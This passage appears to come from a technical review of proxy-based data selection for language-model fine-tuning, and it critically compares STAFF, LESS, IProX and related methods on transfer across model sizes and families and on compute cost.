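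Even without the check, Gemma-2b's scores selected data at least as useful as the data CCS selected with scores from the fine-tuned 7B target. This is good evidence for cross-scale transfer, though the two methods also use different scores. As the third row shows, the untuned target is a worse scorer than the fine-tuned proxy. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model that hasn't been trained on a task cannot judge the task's examples accurately. This is also a reason to doubt the scores used in the check, since they come from the untuned target.

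The proxy from another family was a 160-million-parameter model built like LLaMA. Its selections did worse than random selection on BioInstruct at every pruning rate, although they did better on average on the other two tasks. The check on the large model evidently could not make up for regions based on poor scores. But this proxy was also more than ten times smaller than Gemma-2b and had been trained on a small body of text, so the test does not isolate the effect of using a different family.

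*SPICE* (2026), which presents another selection method, separates the effect of model family from that of size more clearly. With Qwen2-7B as the target, Llama-2-7B selected worse data than Qwen2-7B itself, although the two are about the same size. Small proxies from the target's own family still worked for targets of around 70 billion parameters, which matched or beat full-data fine-tuning with a tenth of the data.

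Zhang and colleagues report a Rand index of 0.92 to 0.94 as evidence that the proxy and target divide the data alike. This index is the share of all pairs of examples that both models put in the same region or both models separate. With 50 regions, most pairs are separated by chance, and two unrelated divisions into equal-sized regions would score about 0.96. STAFF's regions are unequal, which lowers the chance level, but without a correction for chance the index is weak evidence of agreement.

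### Larger targets and an outside test

With Qwen2.5-32B as the target and 90% of DialogSum removed, STAFF's Rouge-L score was 48.9 with a 3-billion-parameter proxy and 49.1 with proxies of 7 and 14 billion. CCS scored 48.6 and random selection 47.1. Selection took 3.0 hours with the smallest proxy and 5.3 with the largest, so the larger proxy was hardly worth the extra time.

Shrinking a proxy by deleting parameters was less useful. Zhang and colleagues removed 70% of Llama-2-7b's parameters. This reduced selection time by only 3.8% and lowered the DialogSum score from 48.2 to 47.7 at the highest pruning rate. The time reduction may be small because ordinary hardware often still processes deleted parameters as zeros.

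In *Data Whisperer*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared STAFF with their own method, which scores examples by how much they help an untuned model answer other questions when placed in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Nemo on 1, 5 or 10% of each of three datasets. STAFF beat random selection in 13 of 18 comparisons, twice by only 0.01 points. Its results ranged from 8.9 points above random selection, on mathematics problems, to 7.0 points below it, on BioInstruct with 1% of the data.

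Two of these settings closely match the original experiments. With Mistral-Nemo and a tenth of the data, STAFF beat random selection by 1.1 points on DialogSum, less than the 1.8 Zhang and colleagues reported. On BioInstruct, it scored 0.3 points below random selection, whereas they reported a lead of 1.0. The training settings differed, but STAFF's advantage is evidently small enough for such differences to erase it.

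The reported timings differ more sharply. Wang and colleagues found that selection with STAFF took 1.04 to 1.39 times as long as fine-tuning on the full dataset, almost the same as GraNd. That is hard to reconcile with the savings Zhang and colleagues measured, since a smaller proxy should take less time to train. A developer considering STAFF should first time the proxy run on the intended hardware.

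## LESS and IProX: gradient influence from a smaller model

S2L and STAFF don't target a particular skill when they select data. A developer who wants one skill, such as answering questions in Bengali, can instead write a few examples of it and look for training data that lowers the loss on them. LESS (2024) finds such data by comparing gradients. IProX (2026) compresses the target model into a smaller proxy, so computing the gradients takes less work. Both build on an influence score called TracIn.

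### TracIn

One training step on an example z changes the loss on another example z′ by about −η g(z)·g(z′). *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) adds up these changes over a training run. In the ideal version, the influence of z on z′ is the total drop in the loss on z′ during the steps that used z. If the model trains on one example at a time, the influences of all the training examples add up to the entire drop in the loss on z′.

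Following every step is impractical, so they save k checkpoints and use

TracIn(z, z′) = η₁ g₁(z)·g₁(z′) + … + η_k g_k(z)·g_k(z′)

where gᵢ is the gradient at checkpoint i and ηᵢ is the step size. A positive score means that training on z lowers the loss on z′. In a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, the gradient estimate of each step's effect had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in loss.

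Here is an invented model with two parameters, two checkpoints and a step size of 0.1. The target example's gradient is (2, 1) at the first checkpoint and (1, 0) at the second.

| Training example | Gradient at checkpoint 1 | Gradient at checkpoint 2 | TracIn score for the target | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, an ordinary answer | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| B, an odd answer | (−1, 4) | (−1, 3) | 0.1 | 2.7 |
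| C, a very short answer | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | 0.7 | 1.8 |

For A, the products with the target are 3 and 1, so its score is 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.4. Self-influence uses the same formula with the example itself as the target.

TracIn scores an example by the effect of the training steps that used it, whereas a datamodel weight estimates how the result of the whole run would differ without the example. The two methods can give different results for duplicates, such as the 400 licence headers in the earlier example. If the target task is writing licences, every copy gets the same high TracIn score, although the model would perform about as well without any one of them. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the copies matter together. For data selection it is a drawback, because all 400 copies would rank near the top.

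### Target influence and self-influence

An example tends to have high self-influence when the model can learn little about it from the rest of the data. Pruthi and colleagues changed the labels of 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images to plausible but wrong ones, and more than 80% of the mislabelled images ranked in the top fifth by self-influence. In *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021), the ImageNet images with the highest self-influence were mislabelled or cluttered, while the labelled object usually filled most of the picture in those with the lowest.

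Those clear, typical pictures are often what a target task needs. If the target is ordinary photographs of cats, a clear photograph of a cat can rank high on target influence because its gradient points the same way as the target's. It ranks low on self-influence because the model learns it easily from other cat pictures. The cat labelled "chair" has high self-influence but would probably raise the loss on the target. The lone Faroese example has high self-influence whatever the target is, but it has high target influence only if the target includes something like Faroese.

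The two scores therefore suit different decisions. Self-influence can find examples to check for errors, or rare examples to protect from pruning. Target influence can find data for a known task, but a developer who keeps only the top-ranked examples discards rare, correct ones that other users need.

TracIn's dot products blur this distinction because a dot product grows with the length of both gradients. A surprising example with a long gradient can therefore get an extreme score for many unrelated targets, which is why Pruthi and colleagues removed misclassified training examples from some of their lists. A common remedy is cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients and so depends only on the angle between them. The scores in the example then become 0.19 for A, −0.01 for B and 0.14 for C, so the ordinary answer comes first. Every example's cosine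 similarity with itself is 1, so an example no longer scores higher for being hard to learn.

### How LESS works

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) adapted TracIn to instruction tuning. It selected training data from a pool of about 270,000 examples, drawn from four instruction datasets. It made a separate selection for each of three benchmarks: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects; TyDiQA, which has questions in nine languages, each about a given passage; and BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. The method needed only a few examples from each benchmark, as few as nine for TyDiQA.

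The developer first warms up the scoring model by fine-tuning it on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs, saving a checkpoint after each. The training uses LoRA, so the gradients cover only the added parameters, which for Llama-2-7B are under 2% of the model's size.

At each checkpoint, the developer then computes a gradient for every candidate in the pool. Adam, the usual optimizer for fine-tuning, rescales each step using running averages of past gradients and their squares, so LESS replaces the plain gradient with the step Γ that Adam would take. A random projection shortens each Γ to 8,192 numbers.

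The score adds up the cosine similarities between the candidate's step and ḡ, the average gradient of the target examples:

score(z) = η₁ cos(ḡ₁, Γ₁(z)) + … + η₄ cos(ḡ₄, Γ₄(z))

If a benchmark has several parts, such as the nine languages of TyDiQA, LESS scores each candidate against every part and keeps its highest score. It then selects the top-scoring 5% of candidates.

Normalizing gradients matters especially for text, because an answer's gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients. These partly cancel when there are many tokens, so longer answers tend to have smaller gradients. Without normalization, LESS selects mostly short answers. The table gives Llama-2-7B's benchmark score after training on each selection, and the average number of tokens in the selected answers.

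| Target | Random: score | Random: tokens | Dot product: score | Dot product: tokens | Cosine: score | Cosine: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 | 105 | 47.3 | 11 | 50.2 | 15 |
| TyDiQA | 52.7 | 105 | 52.3 | 20 | 56.2 | 44 |
| BBH | 38.9 | 105 | 37.4 | 19 | 41.5 | 101 |

With dot products, LESS did worse than random selection on two of the three benchmarks. The normalized version still chose examples with short answers for MMLU, whose questions have one-letter answers. Its selection therefore had about a seventh as much answer text as the random one, but it led to better MMLU results.

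The warm-up is also essential. Data selected with gradients from the original Llama-2-7B gave an average score of 46.2, hardly better than the 46.0 from random data. A warm-up on 5% of the pool raised the score to 49.3, and a warm-up on the whole pool to 50.5. STAFF also did worse with scores from an untuned model.

LESS can find useful data that looks nothing like the target. Given a Bengali question about a passage, methods that match words or internal representations returned Bengali text from other tasks, such as detecting hate speech, while LESS returned an English question about a passage.

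### Selecting with one model and training another

Xia and colleagues also used Llama-2-7B to select data for Llama-2-13B and for Mistral-7B, a model from another family.

| Target model | Benchmark | Full pool | Random 5% | 5% selected by Llama-2-7B | 5% selected by the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | MMLU | 54.5 | 53.4 | 54.6 | 54.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | TyDiQA | 54.3 | 53.0 | 57.5 | 54.6 |
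| Llama-2-13B | BBH | 50.8 | 47.0 | 49.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 60.4 | 60.0 | 60.6 | 61.8 |
| Mistral-7B | TyDiQA | 57.7 | 56.9 | 61.7 | 60.3 |
| Mistral-7B | BBH | 53.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 56.0 |

Data selected by Llama-2-7B beat random data in all six cases and the full pool in five. On average, it was at least as good as data selected by the target itself. But this is weak evidence about small proxies, because Llama-2-7B has more than half as many parameters as one target and about as many as the other.

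Without any fine-tuning, Llama-2-13B scored 55.3 on MMLU and Mistral-7B scored 62.4. Training on any of these datasets lowered both models' scores, and selection only made the drop smaller.

A second test used much smaller proxies from the Pythia family, with TyDiQA as the target task and a single run per setting.

| Target model | Random 5% | Selected by 14M | Selected by 410M | Selected by 1B | Full pool |
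|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 27.2 | 27.2 | 28.0 | 30.9 | 35.5 |
| Pythia-12B | 14.9 | 17.7 | 19.4 | 32.6 | 33.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 52.7 | 48.7 | 53.0 | 51.7 | 54.0 |

Xia and colleagues conclude that even the 14M model can select data for larger Pythia models, but the evidence is thin. The data it selected for the 6.9B model performed only as well as random data. The 12B model's random baseline is also suspiciously low, at little more than half the 6.9B model's, so single runs in this test may be very noisy. The 1B proxy did clearly better within the Pythia family. None of the Pythia proxies helped Llama-2-7B much, and the smallest made it worse.

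### LESS as a baseline in later papers

LESS scores each example on its own, so its top 5% can contain many near-copies. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Pruning by Information Maximization*, kept the LESS score but subtracted a penalty for similarity. Their method, InfoMax, looks for the subset that maximizes

(sum of the examples' scores) − α × (sum of the similarities between selected examples)

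with α setting the strength of the penalty. With 5% of the same pool and Llama-2-7B as the target, InfoMax beat LESS on all three benchmarks. The lead was between 1.1 and 1.5 points on TyDiQA at the smaller budgets. On BBH, InfoMax scored 47.2, above even the 43.2 that Xia and colleagues had obtained with the full pool.

Duplicates matter most when the budget is very small. Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, selected 0.5% of the pool, or 1,350 examples. They used a similar penalty and added synthetic examples for parts of the target task that the selection did not cover. They report that they got better results than LESS in every setting they tested and that most of the gain came from the penalty.

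*PRISM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also tested LESS on newer models. The table gives LESS's lead over random selection, in points, with 5% of the pool. TyDiQA appears twice because the paper measured both partial overlap with the reference answer (F1) and exact matches.

| Target model | MMLU | BBH | TyDiQA, F1 | TyDiQA, exact | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | +1.3 | +3.6 | +5.8 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
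| Llama-2-13B | +1.5 | +1.0 | +4.7 | +4.3 | +1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.6 | −1.3 | +2.0 | +3.8 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.3 | −1.0 | +1.3 |

LESS beat random selection on every measure for the Llama-2 models, but its average lead on Qwen3-8B was only 0.1 points. The newer models had probably already learned most of what they could from this older pool. PRISM, which gives more weight to target examples when the model already assigns a high probability to the desired answer, beat LESS in 16 of the 20 comparisons. LESS did better on MMLU and BBH for Llama-2-7B.

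These comparisons all come from papers that propose a competing method, so they may understate how well LESS performs with careful tuning. *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026) raises a different objection. Because LESS scores examples only by their similarity to the target, it may select some that damage the model's general abilities, which a score on the target benchmark would not show.

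### Building a proxy from the target

LESS has to compute gradients for the entire pool, which took 48 hours on one A100 GPU for Llama-2-7B. The obvious way to reduce this time is to use a smaller model from the same family. In *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) see three problems with such off-the-shelf proxies. Little is known about how they learn from a given dataset, so the developer has to assume that they learn like the target model. They come in only a few sizes, and there is no established way to make their influence scores agree better with the target's.

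IProX, presented at ICLR 2026, makes the proxy by compressing the target model itself. Most of a language model's parameters are in large weight matrices. IProX replaces each n × m matrix W with the product of two thin matrices, A with r columns and B with r rows, which reduces the number of parameters from nm to r(n + m). For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an r of 600 reduces the count to about 29% of the original.

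The standard way to find A and B is singular value decomposition (SVD), which breaks a matrix into simple components ordered by size. Keeping the r largest components gives the smallest possible total squared error in the weights. But small errors in the weights do not guarantee small errors in influence. Chen and colleagues compressed a four-layer network trained on artificial data and measured the rank correlation between its influence scores before and after compression. At low compression, the loss stayed fairly stable while the rank correlation fell much faster. Their weighted version of SVD preserved the influence ranking much better, with about the same effect on the loss. They report this correlation only for the toy network, so we don't know how closely an IProX proxy's ranking of examples matches that of a full language model.

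Influence behaves differently because it depends on gradients. Let h be the input to a layer for one example, and let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. I call δ the error signal to distinguish it from the weight gradient.

The gradient for the layer's weights is then δhᵀ, and the layer's contribution to the influence between two examples is (δ·δ′)(h·h′). Weights that carry large inputs or affect sensitive outputs therefore matter more than other weights of the same size. The next table shows a made-up layer with two separate connections, of which we can keep only one.

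| Connection | Weight | Typical input | Typical error signal | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Ordinary SVD keeps the first connection because its weight is larger. IProX keeps the second, because removing it would affect the loss far more.

For full matrices, IProX chooses the compressed matrix Ŵ that minimizes

‖C_δ^½ (W − Ŵ) C_h^½‖²

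Here C_h is the average of hhᵀ and C_δ is the average of δδᵀ. These second-moment matrices show which directions usually have large inputs and which usually have large error signals. IProX applies SVD to C_δ^½ W C_h^½, keeps the r largest components and then undoes the weighting. It estimates both matrices from a small sample of tokens, which keeps this step fast.

### Aligning the gradients and outputs

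Errors accumulate when every layer is an approximation, so a second stage trains the proxy to imitate the target. The two models' gradients have different shapes and don't allow a direct comparison. If G is the target's gradient for W, the matching gradients for the thin matrices are GBᵀ for A and AᵀG for B. The training loss is

average gradient mismatch + λ × difference between the two models' output probabilities

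where the mismatch is one minus the cosine similarity. The second term keeps the proxy's predictions close to the target's while its gradients change.

The two stages together use 1% of the candidate pool. In the main experiments, the pool was Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions with answers, so Chen and colleagues built each proxy from about 150 examples.

### What the bound guarantees

Chen and colleagues justify the weighting with a bound on how much compressing one layer changes its influence scores:

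average |change in influence| ≤ C × √(average of e²), with e = δᵀ(W − Ŵ)h

The proof makes four assumptions:

- The error signal changes at a limited rate as the layer's output changes.
- The inputs and error signals have finite average squared size.
- For almost every example, the change in the layer's output is never close to perpendicular to the error signal.
- The average e² on the target examples is at most a fixed multiple of the average on the training examples.

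The third assumption is hard to accept. In a layer with thousands of outputs, two vectors are often nearly perpendicular. Minimizing e² also pushes the change in output toward being perpendicular to the error signal, since e is zero whenever they are perpendicular. The compression could then make e small while the gradients still change, and the constant C would grow to compensate.

To a first approximation, e is the change in the loss on one example, so the objective preserves each example's loss directly and its influence only through the bound. The bound also treats one layer at a time, with the other layers unchanged, and it limits the average error without guaranteeing that the ranking of examples stays the same. For these reasons, the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theory is.

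### Results by model family

Chen and colleagues selected 5% of Dolly, or about 750 examples, and fine-tuned each target for four epochs. They used a simpler score than LESS, with one checkpoint, plain gradients and no random projection. The table gives the average over MMLU, BBH and TyDiQA, with the size of each proxy in brackets.

| Target | Selected by the target | Off-the-shelf proxy | Smallest IProX | Middle IProX | Largest IProX |
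|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 49.05 | 47.35 (1B) | 47.54 (1.3B) | 47.94 (1.8B) | 48.97 (2.5B) |
| Gemma3-4B | 45.16 | 44.12 (1B) | 45.65 (1.6B) | 46.53 (2.3B) | 47.06 (3B) |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.69 | 63.81 (1.7B) | 64.18 (1.5B) | 64.42 (2.2B) | 65.32 (3.1B) |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.22 | 59.06 (1.5B) | 60.43 (3.3B) | 60.79 (4.4B) | 61.62 (5.8B) |

Every IProX proxy had a higher average than the off-the-shelf model, and larger proxies did better. But in three of the four families, even the smallest IProX proxy was larger than the off-the-shelf model, so size could explain part of the lead. The fairest test is Qwen3-4B, where a 1.5B IProX proxy beat the 1.7B off-the-shelf model by 0.37 points.

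That lead is small enough to be noise. The tables give one figure per setting, with no spread between runs. For Llama3.2-3B, the TyDiQA score with the smallest proxy is 39.04 in the main table and 39.79 in another. That 0.75-point difference is larger than IProX's 0.63-point margin on TyDiQA with Qwen3-4B. When Chen and colleagues compressed Llama3.2-3B further, removing 90% of the parameters in the compressed layers, the average fell to 46.67, below that of the off-the-shelf 1B model.

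The evidence for the weighting itself is stronger. Replacing the weighting with ordinary SVD while keeping the alignment stage lowered the average for Llama3.2-3B by 2.3 to 2.6 points at all three proxy sizes. Even the 2.5B proxy then did worse than the off-the-shelf 1B model. Skipping the alignment stage lowered the average by about 1 to 2 points, with the largest loss for the smallest proxy.

All three IProX proxies for Llama3.2-3B also beat the off-the-shelf model with pools of worked reasoning problems and of biomedical instructions. They beat it again when Chen and colleagues replaced TracIn with influence functions, which also take into account the curvature of the loss.

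In all four families except Llama3.2, the largest IProX proxy selected better data than the target did. For Gemma3-4B, all three proxies did. Preserving the target's influence more accurately can't explain this, because a perfect copy would select the same examples as the target. Chen and colleagues suggest that compression makes the selections more varied, and the examples the proxies selected were further apart than those the off-the-shelf model chose. The improvement could also be noise.

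The larger gap is that the experiments have no baselines trained on a random 5% of Dolly or on all of it. They show that IProX usually selects better data than a ready-made proxy, but not whether either one beats random selection or comes close to full-data performance.

### The cost of the proxy

Computing influence scores with Llama3.2-3B itself took about 90 minutes on one GH200 GPU, and the off-the-shelf 1B model took about 40. An IProX proxy took 38 to 44 minutes, plus 5 to 7 to build, for a total of roughly 43 to 51, slightly longer than the off-the-shelf model. IProX therefore saved 43 to 52% of the time needed with the 3B model, so the "more than half" in the paper's abstract is the best case.

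Those timings exclude the target's warm-up, which must come first because IProX compresses the warmed-up model. The next table includes the warm-up and the final training. One unit is the compute needed to fine-tune the target on the whole pool for one epoch, and the figures assume that the selected examples are of average length.

| Step | Scoring with the 3B target | Scoring with a 1.3B IProX proxy |
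|---|---|---|
| Warm-up on 5% of the pool | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Building the proxy | none | about 0.07 |
| Gradients for the pool | 1 | 0.43 |
| Four epochs on the selected 5% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1.25 | about 0.75 |

IProX reduces the total by about 40%. Selection saves a lot compared with training for four epochs on the full pool, which would take 4 units, but only about a quarter compared with training for one. The developer also needs hardware that can compute the full target model's gradients for both the warm-up and the alignment stage.

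Another way to reduce the work is to keep the original model and compute less of its gradient. *LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) uses only the gradient of the output layer, which can be calculated from a forward pass. Across four models, five tasks and three budgets, the resulting benchmark scores differed from those of LESS by 1.3 points on average, in either direction, and from those of random selection by 2.6. The two methods ranked individual examples differently, but the combined gradients of their selections pointed partly in the same direction. LESSER scored examples 17.8 times faster than LESS with four checkpoints, and 4.4 times faster than LESS with one.

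## Full-data performance, random baselines and the cost of selection

Faster scoring helps a developer only if the selected data also suits the model trained on it. Three experiments from 2026 chose data with one model and trained another on it, but none used memorization scores. Two ranked examples by their estimated value for target tasks, and the third compared whole subsets.

### Seven subsets at 1.5B and 7B

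*From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to test whole subsets of a pool of 90,000 instructions. Each subset comes from a recipe, an ordered list of steps such as filtering by relevance, removing near-duplicates and drawing at random. The search tries 15 recipes, fine-tunes the small model on each subset, and keeps the subset that gives the best average score on GSM8K, BBH, MMLU and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

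They then took seven subsets from searches with Qwen2.5-1.5B and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each.

| Subset | Score at 1.5B | Rank at 1.5B | Score at 7B | Rank at 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41.96 | 2 | 51.92 | 1 |
| B | 42.23 | 1 | 51.90 | 2 |
| C | 36.29 | 4 | 51.76 | 3 |
| D | 34.79 | 5 | 50.33 | 4 |
| E | 39.06 | 3 | 49.22 | 5 |
| F | 25.74 | 7 | 44.54 | 6 |
| G | 25.90 | 6 | 39.47 | 7 |

The two rankings have a correlation of 0.82. Two unrelated rankings of seven items would agree this well about one time in 60. But much of the agreement comes from subsets F and G, which were far worse than the others at both sizes. Among the other five, the correlation is 0.6, which unrelated rankings would reach about one time in six. Subset C almost tied for first at 7B, although it was 5.9 points behind the best subset at 1.5B.

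The small model could therefore reject very poor subsets, but there is little evidence that it could choose among decent ones. Subset size might explain the rejections. Among 181 recipes that Wu and colleagues evaluated, those that kept at most 20,000 examples averaged 33.4 points, and those that kept 60,000 to 80,000 averaged 40.0. The transfer results don't include the sizes of the seven subsets, so F and G may have just been small. They also don't include the full-data run or a random subset, so we can't tell whether any of the seven was worth selecting for the 7B model.

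### One selection for a 72B and a 3B model

Zhang, Wang and Li (2026), in *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples*, selected 1,000 of 50,000 examples for Qwen3-8B in two steps. They divided the pool into eight domains, such as mathematics, code and dialogue. A predictor trained on the results of trial fine-tuning runs chose how many examples to take from each domain. They then ranked the examples within each domain by an estimate of their individual value. They measured the result by its utility, averaged over the domains:

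utility = (held-out loss before fine-tuning − held-out loss after) / held-out loss before

A negative utility means fine-tuning made the model worse at predicting the held-out text. On Qwen3-8B, the method reached 0.694, compared with 0.549 for random examples. A simpler stratified rule, which took equal numbers of examples from each domain and ranked them by the same values, reached 0.666, giving about four fifths of the method's improvement over random selection.

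To test transfer to a larger model, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-72B on the same 1,000 examples. It scored higher than the 8B model on three of four benchmarks, for example 83.8% against 70.6% on MMLU. A model nine times larger would probably do so after training on almost any reasonable data. They didn't train the 72B model on any other subset, and they acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test whether their selection beats other methods at that size. It shows that reusing the subset on a large model does no obvious harm, except perhaps on IFEval, a test of following instructions, where the 72B model scored lower. Another likely reason for the lower score is that the 72B model was a base model, while the 8B model had already learned to follow instructions.

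The test on Llama-3.2-3B is more informative because it has baselines. It transfers a selection from a larger Qwen model to a smaller Llama model, which reverses the usual proxy arrangement and also crosses model families. With Qwen's domain counts and example values, the selection's utility was 0.030 lower than that of stratified selection, which is not a detectable difference over five runs (p = 0.45). When the example values were recalculated on Llama and only the domain counts came from Qwen, the selection's utility was 0.091 higher than that of stratified selection (p = 0.007).

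| Training data for Llama-3.2-3B | Utility |
|---|---|
| Qwen's domain counts, Llama's example values | 0.281 |
| Equal domain counts, Llama's example values | 0.190 |
| Random 1,000 | 0.076 |
| Full pool of 50,000 | 0.030 |
| Top 1,000 by LESS, scored with Qwen | −0.238 |
| Top 1,000 by EL2N, scored with Qwen | −0.244 |

The last two rows show that one model's ranking may not work for another. Fine-tuning Llama on the data that Qwen's scores ranked highest made it worse than no fine-tuning, while fine-tuning on random data helped a little.

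These results suggest that the right mix of domains transfers better than the ranking of individual examples. But no run used domain counts calculated on Llama, so the experiment doesn't show how much performance was lost by transferring the mix. Differences between model families can't be the whole explanation, because the selection transferred from Qwen beat the stratified rule by 0.070 on Llama-3.1-8B, which is in the same family as the 3B model but close to Qwen3-8B in size.

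### From Qwen3-4B to Mistral-7B

Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, studied how often a developer has to recompute the gradients that LESS uses. Their pool contained 5,000 GSM8K problems and 5,000 general instructions from Dolly, and the target task was GSM8K. They selected 1,000 examples by influence, taking equal numbers from each source and from each of four prompt-length ranges. One version used newly computed gradients for every example, and the other reused most of the gradients from an earlier checkpoint.

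They selected the data with Qwen3-4B and also trained Mistral-7B on it. The table gives the share of GSM8K test problems each model answered correctly.

| Training data | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.427 |
| Selected with new gradients | 0.661 | 0.397 |
| Selected with mostly reused gradients | 0.616 | 0.396 |

Selection with new gradients beat random choice by 13 points on the model that selected the data, but was 3 points worse than random on Mistral. The Mistral comparison has only one selection of each kind, and training noise is large in this setup. When Su and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B on an unchanged subset, accuracy changed by up to 8.9 points, with a standard deviation of 4.25. If Mistral is equally noisy, the difference between two of its runs has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so a 3-point gap doesn't show that random data is better for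 Mistral.

The change from a 13-point lead to a 3-point deficit is stronger evidence that the advantage failed to transfer. This 16-point shift across four runs is just under two standard deviations. The test was meant to check whether reusing gradients does harm after transfer, and the nearly identical scores of 0.397 and 0.396 suggest that it doesn't. Because the test changes both the family and the size of the model, it can't show which of the two matters.

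### Counting the compute for selection

Most studies of data selection fix the number of training examples and ask which subset works best. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, presented at ICLR 2025, instead fixes the total compute K and requires that

compute to train on the subset + compute to score every example in the pool ≤ K

A method that uses a lot of compute for scoring then leaves less for training. The study compares random choice with four methods. BM25 matches words between the candidates and sample questions from the target task, and Embed compares their internal representations in a 220-million-parameter text model. PPL ranks candidates by perplexity and LESS ranks them by gradient influence, both always using a 7B model for scoring. The experiments covered more than 600 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 2.5 to 100% of a pool of about 100 million tokens.

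The next table converts the study's operation counts into shares of the compute for one epoch on the full pool.

| Target | Embed | PPL, scored with 7B | LESS, scored with 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1% | 33% | 180% |
| 13B | 0.5% | 18% | 96% |
| 70B | 0.1% | 3% | 17% |

BM25 needs almost no compute. For a 7B target, scoring with LESS takes more compute than training on the full dataset for one epoch, so LESS can save compute only if several training runs reuse the scores.

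With the same number of training examples, LESS consistently gave the best models. With the same total compute, BM25 and Embed were better for the 7B and 13B targets, while PPL and LESS were better at 70B once the developer trained on more than about 5% of the data.

The study also fits a curve for each method, in which performance rises with compute and then levels off. It estimates from these curves that PPL becomes worthwhile when the target is about 5 times larger than the scoring model, and LESS when it is about 10 times larger. The 5-times figure is for a 35B target that the study did not train. The curves also assume that all methods reach the same performance after a full epoch, which excludes the possibility that a subset beats the full data.

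The 10-times ratio comes from enlarging the target while keeping the scoring model at 7B, so a developer with a 7B target can't assume that a 0.7B proxy will work. A smaller proxy needs less compute but may produce worse scores, as the smallest proxies did in the LESS and IProX experiments.

Reusing scores across only a few tasks may not justify the compute. When the study used a 7B scoring model and spread the compute for the gradients over several target tasks, LESS matched the best alternatives at 10 tasks and surpassed them at 20. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* likewise recommends using a resource-intensive method only if enough later training will benefit from it.

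Published compute savings can depend on how many training runs are counted. Zhang and colleagues report that their method takes 43% less compute than full-data training (16.6 GPU hours against 29.2), but both totals include five training runs with different seeds. A developer who trains once would need about 16.1 hours with their method, nearly three times the 5.8 hours needed to train on the full pool. Their method would use less compute in total only from the third run onward. They also count the 16 hours of trial runs toward their own method but not toward the stratified rule, although they note that counting them toward both would make the totals equal.

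Su and colleagues reduce the compute by reusing gradients from an earlier checkpoint. They rank the pool with those gradients, recompute gradients for only the top 30%, and then rank again. In all seven settings they tested, this found the same top 1,000 examples as recomputing everything, provided the earlier checkpoint did not come from the unstable beginning of training. The first selection still needs gradients for the whole pool, so the saving begins with the second. On Qwen3-4B, a full selection took 4,049 seconds and a later one with reuse took 1,201, while training on the 1,000 selected examples took about 1,430. At that speed, training on all 10,000 examples would take about four hours. Computing gradients at four checkpoints, as LESS does, would take about 4.4 hours, or 2.1 with reuse.

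### The break-even point

A developer can estimate the saving from a proxy before running it. Let f be the share of the pool's tokens that the target will train on, and r the proxy's size divided by the target's. Let p be the number of passes the proxy makes over the pool, where a pass that computes gradients counts as 1 and a pass that only measures the loss counts as 1/3. If the target trains for E epochs, then

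total compute / compute for full-data training = f + pr/E

Selection saves compute if the result is below 1.

For a pool of 50 million tokens and a 0.5B proxy, one pass with gradients takes 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations by the earlier rule of thumb, or about 7% of the compute for a one-epoch fine-tune of a 7B model on the full pool. If the developer keeps 30% of the tokens, scoring and fine-tuning together take about 37%. If the score needs only the loss, the pass takes 2.4% and the total is about 32%. These percentages are the same for a pool of any size.

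The next table shows different proxy sizes and shares of tokens kept, assuming one pass with gradients and one epoch of training for a 7B target.

| Proxy | Keep 10% | Keep 30% | Keep 50% | Keep 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 11% | 31% | 51% | 81% |
| 0.5B | 17% | 37% | 57% | 87% |
| 1.5B | 31% | 51% | 71% | 101% |
| 3B | 53% | 73% | 93% | 123% |
| 7B | 110% | 130% | 150% | 180% |

Shrinking the proxy below about half a billion parameters saves little compute, because training the target model takes most of it. A developer who switched from a 0.5B proxy to a 70M one would save only 6 points, and could lose more than that in selection quality.

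Assuming only one pass is optimistic, since most methods also have to train the proxy. The next table still uses the 0.5B proxy and 30% of the tokens.

| Scoring procedure | Passes p | Total, target trains 1 epoch | Total, target trains 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loss per example, no proxy training | 1/3 | 32% | 31% |
| One gradient per example, no proxy training | 1 | 37% | 32% |
| Three epochs of proxy training, then one gradient, as in STAFF | 4 | 59% | 40% |
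| Three epochs of proxy training and 12 loss measurements, as in S2L | 7 | 80% | 47% |

Each percentage in the last column is a share of a three-epoch run on the full pool. Training the target model for longer makes selection more attractive because the scores don't have to be recomputed.

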